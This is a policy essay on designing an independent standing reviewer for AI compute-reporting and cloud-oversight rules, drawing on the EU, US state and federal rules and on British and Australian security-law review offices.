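# Designing an independent reviewer for AI compute reporting and cloud oversight rules

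## Compute reporting, cloud oversight and what a standing reviewer does

Compute reporting rules require companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority about very large training runs, the long calculations in which a model learns from data. Cloud oversight rules require companies that rent out computing power to identify certain customers, keep records or report certain uses. The European Union has a reporting duty in force. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a licensing rule for remote access to advanced chips.

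Officials who apply compute reporting and cloud oversight rules learn confidential company information, and much of what they do with it will not be public. Some countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia, have addressed the same problem in counter-terrorism and surveillance law by creating a standing reviewer, a permanent, independent office that examines how a law operates and publishes findings but does not enforce it. How well such an office would suit compute rules depends first on what the rules require and who must comply.

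### Why regulators count compute

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes. Engineers can estimate that total by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use 990 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that a run achieves 30 per cent of that speed. On those figures, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days and 10^26 in a little over a year. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, and lawmakers have mostly set it at either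 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The argument for regulating AI through compute starts from the fact that chips are physical objects. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and its size is a number that an outsider can check. A handful of firms dominate several steps of chip production, and only large companies can pay for a run at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They estimate that renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million. That floor is cautious, since the hourly price and chip speed they give imply a bill of more than $500 million.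 At either price, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP should leave almost all computer users unaffected, at least initially.

Training compute is a poor guide to danger in some cases, as the same authors acknowledge. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly accounted for this by setting a second, far lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data. Compute works better as a filter than as a measure of risk because an authority can learn the figure while a run is in progress or being planned, long before anyone can test the finished model.

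### The rules in December 2026

The clearest reporting duty now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

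California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead uses compute to decide which developers have obligations, and doesn't require anyone to file the compute figure itself. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish safety information about it and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit.

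The US federal government came closest to a true compute report in 2024. In January, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on very large computing clusters. Neither proposal was binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports. The customer-identification proposal also rests on a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which the revocation did not affect.

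The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in July. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, would become a "frontier developer". It would have to publish a report with each new model and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation.

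The verification organisations are the most original part of the bill. Each would need a licence from the Under Secretary, who must first find that it is independent of the AI industry. A verification organisation would judge whether a company's safety framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. It would see unredacted material and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. None of the filings listed in the bill includes a compute total, although each company must know its total to tell whether the Act applies. The Under Secretary could add the figure to some filings by regulation.

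The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, while the rewritten version would displace only less strict state laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and any bill the present Congress leaves unfinished lapses when it ends in early January.

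Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, takes a different approach in two bills summarised in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). S.5061 sets no compute threshold. It covers models that perform well on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, and would require their developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access 21 days before release. S.5054 would require operators of data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more to disclose their power and water use. Two other arrangements are voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported that the accord leaves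 the companies to police themselves.

The newest binding rule covers cloud computing and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It targets Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China, or from other countries under US arms embargoes, remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, and 12 million units is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

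| Rule | Threshold | Who must act, and how | Recipient or overseer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Model providers notify within two weeks | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developers publish safety information and report incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | In force |
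| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | State financial services department | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Developers undergo an outside audit | Outside auditor | Enacted |
| Commerce reporting rule, September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Developers and cluster owners report quarterly | Commerce | Proposed only; parent order revoked January 2025 |
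| Commerce customer-identification rule, January 2024 | None for identity checks; large training runs for reports | Cloud providers identify foreign customers | Commerce | Proposed only; parent order partly revoked |
| Commerce remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million total processing performance | Chip suppliers and data centres obtain licences and check customers | Commerce | In force as an interim rule |
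| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending tiers | Developers report incidents; larger ones undergo audit and verification | Under Secretary of Commerce | Proposed; under revision |
| S.5061 | Capability test | Developers give access 21 days before release | NSA | Proposed |
| S.5054 | 25 megawatts | Data-centre operators disclose power and water use | Energy Department; Environmental Protection Agency | Proposed |
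| Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier models | Developers may submit models for testing | Federal government | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatory companies | Companies adopt internal controls and outside audit | Company boards and auditors | Voluntary |

### How the rules could reach ordinary cloud customers

Rules of this kind can come to cover people who have never trained a large model, sometimes without being amended. Customers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers more of them. Sastry and colleagues report the sceptics' worry that even a high threshold for customer checks will end up covering a sizable part of the AI industry. Checking some customers also tends to require questioning all of them. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has asked everybody, so the January 2024 proposal would have affected Americans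 too. New uses for the data can also widen a rule's reach. For example, a hypothetical register of who rents chips, set up to find dangerous training runs, would be of obvious interest to tax investigators and immigration officers. Lawmakers may also choose a proxy for AI that covers much more than AI, as S.5054 does with its 25-megawatt threshold, which includes data centres that run no AI.

The November rule changed how Commerce applies the export regulations to cloud computing. Commerce had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and notes that the department had lobbied for a new statute, apparently because it believed it needed one. Commerce then issued the rule without the statute. According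 to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department also maintains that renting such compute to Chinese firms has been unlawful since 2023, which surprised companies that had read the earlier rules as allowing it.

The rule has the narrow stated aim of stopping companies from getting round existing chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). It has always been an export control, so it is not an example of a safety law that drifted from its purpose. But its threshold is far below any set for frontier AI. At 30 per cent of full speed, 760 H100 chips would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. Suppliers must also ask whether the customers of foreign data centres come from the listed countries and, as Jones Day explain, treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A Malaysian hospital or a Brazilian bank that rents chips needs no licence,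 but it may have to tell its provider who owns it.

### The safeguards on offer

Sastry and colleagues anticipated several of these problems and proposed limits on compute rules, set in statute where possible. Their substantive safeguards restrict which controls the state may impose, what information a regulator may request, and which entities a rule may cover. Their procedural safeguards govern how the state acts, and include public notice and comment before a rule takes effect, whistle-blower protection, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, court review, advisory boards, and public reports on the regulator's activities. Sastry and colleagues also want regulators to re-examine their thresholds and methods at least once a year and check whether the rules are achieving their goals.

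The paper presents these safeguards as a menu, calls many of its ideas exploratory, and includes no evidence on how the safeguards have worked elsewhere. It also acknowledges that tight statutory limits conflict with the flexibility that a fast-changing technology demands. Still, the menu is a useful checklist. The November rule took effect on publication, with a 60-day comment period afterwards, so the public could object only once the rule was in force. The FRONTIER Act does better on that point because it requires ordinary notice and comment for every regulation. It also provides for court review and for expert panels to advise on licences, but it contains no protection for whistle-blowers and no consumer advocate.

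Neither the paper nor the bill provides for a standing reviewer. The paper says regulators should ensure that the yearly re-examination happens, but does not specify who would carry it out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the framework regulations every year and the thresholds every two years, so the department would be reviewing its own work. The Under Secretary would also send Congress a yearly summary of incidents. The only outside body with a continuing task would be the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It would report each year on the verification organisations, covering their number, capacity and independence from the industry. This would be valuable for understanding the market for auditors, but it would not cover whether 10^26 is the right threshold or what officials had done with the reports they received.

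Congressional committees can already ask those questions, but they depend heavily on what a department chooses to tell them, and their interest rises and falls with the news. Adding another office would also give more people access to trade secrets, which is a serious concern for any design.

### What each body would do with one compute report

To see how the reviewer differs from related bodies, suppose that a statute requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A company files a report giving a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the dates of the run and the name of the cloud provider whose chips it rented.

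The regulator's staff check that the report is complete, compare its total with whatever the cloud provider has filed, and send the company questions. If the report is false or late, the regulator can begin the penalty process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would bring the case, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and each day counted as a separate violation.

An auditor visits the company, goes through its chip-hour logs, recalculates the total and checks whether the company left out later fine-tuning. Its conclusion covers only that company. The audited company usually pays the auditor, so the bill bars either from holding a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result.

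A court would see the report only if somebody sued. The company might claim that a customer did the fine-tuning and that its own total falls below the reporting threshold. The judge would settle that dispute, and the ruling would guide later ones, but a judge cannot look for problems that no party has raised. Courts also could not review a provisional emergency order issued by the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, which can last 45 days, until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims.

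An inspector general is an investigator whom American law places inside a department to look for waste and misconduct. The inspector general would focus on how officials handled the report, including who opened it and whether anyone passed it to a competitor or left it on an insecure system. Inspectors general also evaluate whole programmes, so their work overlaps with a reviewer's more than an auditor's or a court's does. But their authority is limited to their own department. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule that Commerce now enforces. Commerce's inspector general could examine the enforcement but would have little authority over the people who drafted the rule.

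A standing reviewer examines the law itself, whichever bodies apply it. It would read the 1.3 × 10^26 report alongside all the others from that year and ask how many had led the regulator to act. It would also check whether the runs that most worried technical staff had fallen below the reporting threshold, whether the regulator had shared the data with other agencies and under what power, and how many cloud customers with no connection to frontier AI had been through identity checks. It would then publish its findings and might recommend that the legislature raise the threshold, lower it or repeal the duty. It could not correct the company's figure or fine anybody. Had such an office existed in the United States in November 2026, it could have examined whether the export control statute covers renting compute at all. As things stand, that question is left to lawyers' comments on an interim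 rule and to any lawsuits.

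## Setting the reviewer's mandate and powers

A reviewer's mandate is the legal text that sets what it may examine and by what test. If a standing reviewer had existed when Commerce issued its remote-access rule, the reviewer's freedom to question the rule would have depended on that text. Drafters of a mandate for compute rules can borrow from two security-law offices, one British and one Australian, but they first need to decide which kind of oversight they want.

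### Three kinds of oversight job

Oversight offices in security law review how a law operates, inspect individual uses of a power, or approve uses in advance. British surveillance law has all three. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, independent Judicial Commissioners must approve certain kinds of warrant. They work under an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office (IPCO) also inspects how more than 600 public authorities use their powers, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2023). Outsiders have reviewed the Act itself. The UK government has published one such review by David Anderson, a barrister who had earlier spent six years as the country's reviewer of terrorism law.

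For compute rules, approval in advance would mean that a judge or an expert panel signs off before the regulator takes a particular step, such as demanding a cloud provider's customer records or suspending a training run. Britain has a similar system for notices that impose duties on telecoms operators. A minister decides to issue or vary a notice, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has the final say on whether to approve it, according to the Home Office's response to a consultation on the regime. Approval makes most sense where nobody can undo a mistake, since a critical report a year later does not give a company back its trade secrets or the weeks it lost to a stopped run. But most compute duties apply automatically, so there is no decision to approve. For example, a developer has to notify the European Commission because its model passed 10^25 FLOP, not because an official selected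 it. Approval would fit the FRONTIER Act's provisional emergency orders much better, since the courts would have almost no power over them.

An inspector works after the event and case by case. When IPCO inspected Police Scotland in June 2021, it examined warrants that officers had modified and found full justification for the conduct authorised, according to Police Professional's *Police compliance with covert investigatory powers ‘generally high’, says Investigatory Powers Commissioner*. A compute inspector would go through the regulator's access logs report by report, much as an inspector general might. Few other methods would catch an official who passed a customer list to the tax authority. With thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, there would be few enough reports for an inspector to read every one, but there would be far more customer identification files, so the inspector would have to sample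 them. Inspection can't establish whether the rule itself is any good, because officials might comply perfectly with a threshold that catches the wrong companies.

Review is the job that addresses that question, which is the most pressing one for compute rules because nobody yet knows whether the thresholds are in the right place or whether the filings are useful. Review is also cheap. The British reviewer of terrorism law has been a single part-time lawyer with a little help. The three jobs overlap slightly. Since 2012, the same reviewer has also been able to consider whether police followed the rules for people they held for more than 48 hours under the Terrorism Acts. A compute reviewer could have a similarly narrow power to look at individual files as evidence of how the law works, without becoming an inspectorate.

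### The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

The British office grew out of emergency law. On 21 November 1974, bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act. The Act banned the IRA, allowed ministers to exclude people from Great Britain or Northern Ireland, and gave the police wide powers of arrest and detention. Parliament had to renew these powers every six months, and later every year.

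In *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, Anderson (2014) traces independent review to those renewal debates. In 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, wanted to reassure people who did not support the IRA but were worried about civil liberties. That December the government asked Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how the Acts were working, particularly how effective they were and how they affected liberty. Shackleton talked to the police, studied Home Office procedures and heard from interested groups, and his successors have broadly followed the same method. He found some of the powers much more valuable than others. The government accepted several of his recommendations, including the publication of quarterly statistics, which Anderson calls crucial for every later reviewer. It rejected his advice to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse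 in Great Britain.

Review became annual in 1984. Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the reviewer would look at how the authorities used the powers and consider whether Parliament needed to know of any change in that use. The reviewer would be someone whose reputation would lend weight to conclusions that rested partly on secret evidence, but would not be a judge. He or she would see all relevant papers, including sensitive security information. When the Terrorism Act 2000 made the powers permanent, Parliament lost its yearly vote on most of them, and many members thought this made regular review more necessary. John Rowe, then the reviewer, concluded from those debates that he should review how the Act had operated and judge whether the country still needed it.

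Statute now requires the minister to appoint someone to review the Terrorism Act 2000 and part of the Terrorism Act 2006, as UK Human Rights Blog's *“Cautious rebalancing” of terrorism laws in favour of liberty should continue* (2012) explains. In 2014 the reviewer also had to report every year on asset freezing and the measures that restrict terrorism suspects outside prison. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 was outside the remit, although the government had accepted in principle that it should be included. Parliament changed the reporting duty again in 2015, according to Anderson's later paper, *Shades of Internal Review* (2017). The National Security Act 2023 then extended the model to state threats, such as espionage and sabotage on behalf of foreign governments, and ministers gave that work to Jonathan Hall, who was already reviewing terrorism law.

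Anderson describes the office as combining three features, none of them remarkable alone. The reviewer is independent of government, has unrestricted access to secret documents and the people who handle them, and has their conclusions published promptly whether or not ministers like them. All three are needed, because an independent critic without access cannot answer a minister who claims to know something the critic doesn't, and someone with access whose reports are not published is a government adviser. In the lecture version of the article, *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014), Anderson remarked that he knew of only two governments in the world that invited review on those terms.

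He also acknowledged that the office can do harm. Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 let police stop and question travellers at ports without suspicion. In 2011 a judge refused to let a challenge to that power go ahead, noting that the annual reports of Lord Carlile, Anderson's predecessor, had confirmed that the power was effective and necessary. Anderson concluded that review can shield a power from other forms of scrutiny. This is a real risk for compute rules, because a regulator whose threshold has passed an annual review will quote the review to anyone who complains.

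### Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor

In the speech *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Bill 2010*, Hawke, a member of the Australian parliament, named the British office as the inspiration for Australia's monitor. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, explains in *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor* that Australia created the office because earlier reviews of security law had been sporadic and incomplete, and often left out important and controversial laws.

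The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* gave Australia's Monitor a much fuller legal basis than its British model had. Anderson found the references to his own post in British statutes scattered and uninformative, while the Australian Act set out the Monitor's functions, powers, duties and immunities in 34 sections, including a power to compel evidence. Elphick (2021), in *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Amendment Bill 2021*, a digest for members of parliament, explains that the Monitor examines the operation, effectiveness and implications of counter-terrorism and national security laws. The Monitor considers whether these laws contain appropriate safeguards for individual rights, remain proportionate to the threat, and remain necessary. The Monitor also assesses each year whether the authorities have used counter-terrorism laws for matters unrelated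 to terrorism and national security, according to a summary from the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions.

A review can start in four ways. The Prime Minister or the Attorney-General can refer a matter, and so can the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS). A statute can require a review of a particular law by a certain time, or the Monitor can begin an own-motion review without a request. According to INSLM's *What can the Monitor review?*, the own-motion power covers only a list of named laws, plus any other federal law to the extent that it relates to counter-terrorism and national security. When a Monitor wanted to examine how courts sentence children for terrorism offences, the office had to ask for a referral because the subject fell outside this power. Own-motion findings also had to wait for the annual report, but a bill introduced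 in 2021 sought to change that.

Defining the mandate as a list of named laws also makes it easier to claim that the reviewer's work is finished. When the government introduced a bill to abolish the Monitor in March 2014, the Prime Minister's reasons included the claim that all the relevant legislation had already been reviewed. The office survived, and INSLM's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026) came out in January 2026.

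### The review of the Assistance and Access Act

The closest precedent for reviewing compute rules is the Monitor's study of an encryption law, the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018. Encryption was making it harder for police and intelligence agencies to read data they had lawfully obtained, and the Act let them enlist technology companies. An agency could ask a company for help through a technical assistance request, which the company could refuse. An agency head could issue a technical assistance notice, which compelled the company to give help it was already able to give. The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the communications minister, could issue a technical capability notice, which compelled the company to build a new capability. The law covered companies throughout the communications supply chain, in Australia and abroad, and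 they could not tell customers about a specific request or notice.

The committee tabled 17 recommendations on 5 December 2018, and Parliament passed both the amendments and the Act the next day, the last sitting day of the year. Two months later, Hastie (2019), the committee's chair, told Parliament that the timetable had prevented the committee from explaining what its recommendations were meant to achieve. One recommendation was that the Monitor should review the Act within 18 months.

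The committee made the referral in March 2019 and asked James Renwick, then the Monitor, to report by June 2020. He was to judge whether the law was necessary and proportionate to the threats, and how it affected human rights. The Law Council of Australia's *Review of the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act* noted that his review was meant to inform one the committee was already conducting. Renwick took written submissions, held public and private hearings, and consulted in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to INSLM's *TOLA Act*, the public hearings took place on 20 and 21 February 2020 and he finished the report on 30 June. He put a small amount of classified material in an annex for ministers and the committee, and the committee published the rest on 10 July, as PJCIS (2020) announced. He called it the most complex and difficult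 report he had produced.

The legal blog barnoldlaw (2020) reproduces Renwick's overview and most of his recommendations. Companies and civil society groups complained mainly that nobody independent authorised the notices, that nobody independent assessed whether they were technically sound, and that the Act defined its technical terms badly. Renwick largely accepted all three complaints. The non-government submissions were unanimous that a judge or tribunal member with expert technical advice should authorise the notices. According to the hearing transcript, INSLM (2020), the Law Council added that data and possibly jobs might move offshore if customers stopped trusting Australian services. Cloud providers would no doubt make the same argument about customer identification rules.

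The agencies replied that a notice never authorised access to anyone's data, because access still required a separate warrant. Renwick rejected this argument. The agencies had justified the Act as necessary because it would make intercepted data readable again, so in his view that effect also had to count when judging whether the Act was proportionate. A compute reviewer is likely to hear a similar argument from a regulator who says that a report is only a number, even though the reason for collecting the number is to inform further action.

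In INSLM's *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, Renwick concluded that the Act was, or was likely to be, necessary with two exceptions, one of which was that the powers were too narrow because anti-corruption agencies should have them too. He found that the Act would be proportionate only if parliament adopted his central recommendations. He wanted to move the power to issue compulsory notices from agency heads and the Attorney-General to an existing tribunal, where a retired judge with the new title of Investigatory Powers Commissioner would lead the work with help from technical experts. The Act barred notices that would create a "systemic weakness" or a "systemic vulnerability" in a product. Renwick proposed deleting the second term as redundant and defining the first by its effect, so that the bar would cover any act that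 created a material risk of an unauthorised outsider reaching other people's secure information. Under his proposals, notices would also no longer be available for many lesser offences, and an engineer employed by a company would not count as a provider in his or her own right.

Access Now (2020), a digital rights group, welcomed the recommendations and urged parliament to adopt them. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the government held back its response until the committee had finished. The committee was due to report by 30 September 2020 but did so in December 2021. It recommended keeping the powers, with more safeguards and oversight, and made 29 recommendations of its own. James Paterson, who chaired the committee by then, remarked in PJCIS's *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime* that some of the industry's worst fears had not come true.

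It is unclear how much of either set of recommendations became law. Renwick also asked that future Monitors be able to review the Assistance and Access Act again on their own initiative, but that change seems not to have happened. The Monitor's office has a web page listing the laws that Monitors can review this way, and the Act is not on the list. The page is fairly recent, since it mentions a review required by a 2023 citizenship law.

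That omission matters because Renwick did his work before any agency head or minister had issued a compulsory notice. Companies were already agreeing to voluntary requests, but he had to predict how the strongest powers would operate. Paterson's remark suggests that some of the fears companies had raised were too pessimistic, although secrecy makes that hard to check from outside. The next Monitor was best placed to compare the forecasts with events, but would have needed someone's permission to do it.

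### A model mandate for compute rules

No legislature has adopted a mandate of this kind for compute rules. An illustrative one could require the reviewer to answer six questions:

1. Which developers, cloud providers and customers do the rules reach in practice, and are they the ones the legislature meant to reach?
2. Have officials used compute reports and customer records only for the purposes stated in the law?
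3. What do the rules cost companies and customers outside frontier AI?
4. What have officials done that they could not have done without this information?
5. Can those who must comply protect their confidential information and contest a demand?
6. Is each duty still necessary, and is it proportionate to the risk?

The question about reach comes first because a fixed compute threshold catches more companies as training runs grow, while more efficient methods may let some of the models that worry officials fall below it. The question includes the words "in practice" because the text of a statute will not show this drift. British experience with section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a power to search people without suspicion, supports this. Police used it more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009, mostly in London and on the railways, and about 40 per cent of the people they stopped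 were not white. Because somebody had counted the searches, Lord Carlile could tell the police that they were overusing the power.

The question about purpose is adapted from the Australian Monitor's yearly check for unrelated uses. It is useful only if the law states a purpose. A statute that allowed Commerce to share customer records "for any lawful purpose" would permit almost any use, and a good reviewer would report that as a defect in the statute.

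The reviewer should be asked separately about compliance burden, because the established tests leave it out. The Australian test covers individual rights, threats and necessity, and Shackleton's terms of reference covered effectiveness and liberty. Renwick heard much from industry, but mostly about trust, definitions and who should sign the notices. The burden of a compute rule could fall largely on people who have no lobbyist at a hearing. Suppose a cloud provider sends 20,000 customers a form that takes three hours to fill in. No single hospital or bank would bother to complain, but the customers would spend 60,000 hours in total. This might help the provider find two or three customers that the rule was written for.

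If the reviewer asks what officials did with the information, a regulator can't show that a reporting duty is effective just by counting the reports it received. But a list of officials' actions would miss some benefits, since the duty may also deter a developer from hiding a run or give officials a baseline they will only need in a crisis. The reviewer should therefore treat an empty list as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof that the duty has failed.

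The question about confidential information and contesting demands extends the Australian concern for individual rights to companies. Renwick had to consider both individuals and companies, and wanted his tribunal to protect commercial secrets as carefully as classified ones. The question of necessity and proportionality comes last because its answer depends on the answers to the earlier questions. A reviewer who started with it would have little to weigh except the government's account of the threat.

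Three further clauses would address problems that the British and Australian offices have had. The reviewer should be able to begin any review on its own initiative. It should be able to examine powers that officials have not yet used, as Renwick did. Every report should list what the reviewer did not examine, so that a court or a minister can't treat silence as approval. Anderson also suggested replacing the duty to cover the same laws every year with a power to choose among them, after consulting the minister and the relevant parliamentary committees. A compute reviewer would need that freedom from the start, because there are a dozen rules and proposals in the United States and Europe.

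### A mandate that is too narrow, or too wide

Much of any such regime lies outside the Act itself, so a mandate to review "the operation of the Act" may be incomplete. The UK government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2025) acknowledges that guidance and codes of practice contain much of the detail on how British authorities use surveillance powers. Practice can also go beyond the guidance. Anderson found that police at ports claimed a power to download and keep the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion or a warrant. His reports were the first to make public this claim, which a reviewer who studied only the statute would have missed.

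The limits of a narrow mandate would show even sooner under American federal rules. A reviewer confined to compute statutes would have nothing to review, because the rules so far consist of a regulation under an older export control statute, the Commerce Department's changing advice on what that statute covers, and voluntary arrangements for testing and audit.

The remedy is to define the reviewer's subject by function. The mandate could cover any statute, regulation, licence condition, guidance or agreement through which the government obtains information about large-scale computing or its customers, or sets conditions on its use. If the mandate includes voluntary agreements, some companies may share less because they know that another office will see what they provide. Limiting the reviewer to the government's side of these agreements would reduce that risk. The reviewer could ask officials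 what they requested, what they received and what they did with it, but companies would not have to provide anything beyond what they had already volunteered.

Drafters who are worried about gaps may be tempted to give the reviewer too broad a role. For example, if a developer asks whether a round of fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold and the reviewer answers, other developers will treat the answer as a ruling, the regulator will have to follow or contradict it, and companies will have two offices to satisfy. In the next annual review, the reviewer will also have to assess a definition it helped to write. Renwick's proposed Commissioner shows how easily this could happen. The same retired judge would have helped to decide on notices, issued guidelines, monitored the system and reported on it every year. That may be a sensible design for a tribunal, but nobody in it would have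 been independent enough to report that the tribunal itself was a mistake.

A few prohibitions would keep the jobs separate. The reviewer should not rule on whether a company has complied, issue guidance, set thresholds or approve individual demands. It could still read a sample of company files, and it should pass any suspected breach to the regulator or the inspector general. When it receives a question like the one about fine-tuning, it can send the developer to the regulator and note in its report that the definition is unclear. The reviewer's remit should also be limited to a defined subject. The British reviewer has taken on extra work for ministers, such as a study of terrorism in prisons, without changing the office's role, because the work was still about terrorism. An instruction to review "the effects of AI" would have no such limit and would cover unrelated subjects such as the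 use of AI in school essays.

### Whether sunset clauses, courts or audits would be enough

Some will object that a legislature doesn't need another office, because it can give the rules an expiry date, leave abuses to the courts and have companies audited.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, forces a decision. Britain's emergency surveillance Act of July 2014 was due to lapse at the end of 2016, and the deadline led Parliament to replace it in full with the Investigatory Powers Act (UK government, 2023). Parliament had help in writing the new Act from three expert reviews, one of them Anderson's, which made 198 recommendations in total, according to a UK government report. Renewal dates alone have a poor record. Jellicoe, who reviewed the terrorism laws in 1983, criticised the annual debates on renewing them as brief and perfunctory, and the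 debates never led to repeal. Lord Carlile told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that they were "a bit of a fiction". Compute thresholds may go out of date fast enough to justify an expiry date too, but somebody independent has to gather the evidence before that date. The Home Office, however, carried out the five-year review of the 2016 Act internally, according to Wiggin's *Home Secretary publishes statutory report on operation of the Investigatory Powers Act*, a law firm's summary. The FRONTIER Act would likewise have the Under Secretary review the department's own rules.

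Courts, unlike reviewers, can hold a government to the law. Anderson lists five reforms that loosened British terrorism law between 2010 and 2012, and attributes two to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. He gives most of the credit to the election manifestos of the governing parties and little to reviewers like himself, which suggests that a reviewer alone may not be able to bring down a bad rule. But judges can only decide the cases that people bring. Australia's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Bill 2018* excluded decisions on its notices from the main judicial review statute, and a customer who never learns of a notice can't challenge it by any route. A cloud customer who fills in an ownership form will rarely have a reason to sue. Courts also use reviewers' work. Between 2003 and 2014, more than 30 British cases referred to reviewers'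 statistics, evidence or opinions.

Audits are the weakest of the three substitutes, because an auditor takes the rule as given and won't visit the hospital that filled in the form. They would still be useful to a reviewer who could read a year's audits together. If auditors at five companies had all struggled to count fine-tuning, the definition would probably be at fault.

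## Choosing the host institution and protecting independence

A reviewer's power to recommend repealing a rule means little if the officials who administer the rule can dismiss the reviewer or cut off the office's money. How much power they have to do this depends largely on the host institution, the body that houses the office and handles its staff and budget. In the United States, for example, President Trump removed three members of the country's surveillance watchdog in January 2025, and more than a year later it still had too few members to act as a board.

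### Six possible hosts

Existing offices suggest six possible hosts for a compute reviewer. None of them has the job today.

| Host | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointee supported by a ministry (UK terrorism law reviewer) | Minister | Little protection in statute | Ministry | Wide, by long practice | The minister chooses and pays the critic |
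| Statutory monitor (Australia) | Governor-General, after the government consults the opposition leader | Listed grounds, such as misbehaviour or incapacity | Set by government and parliament | Power to compel evidence | The government decides on a second term |
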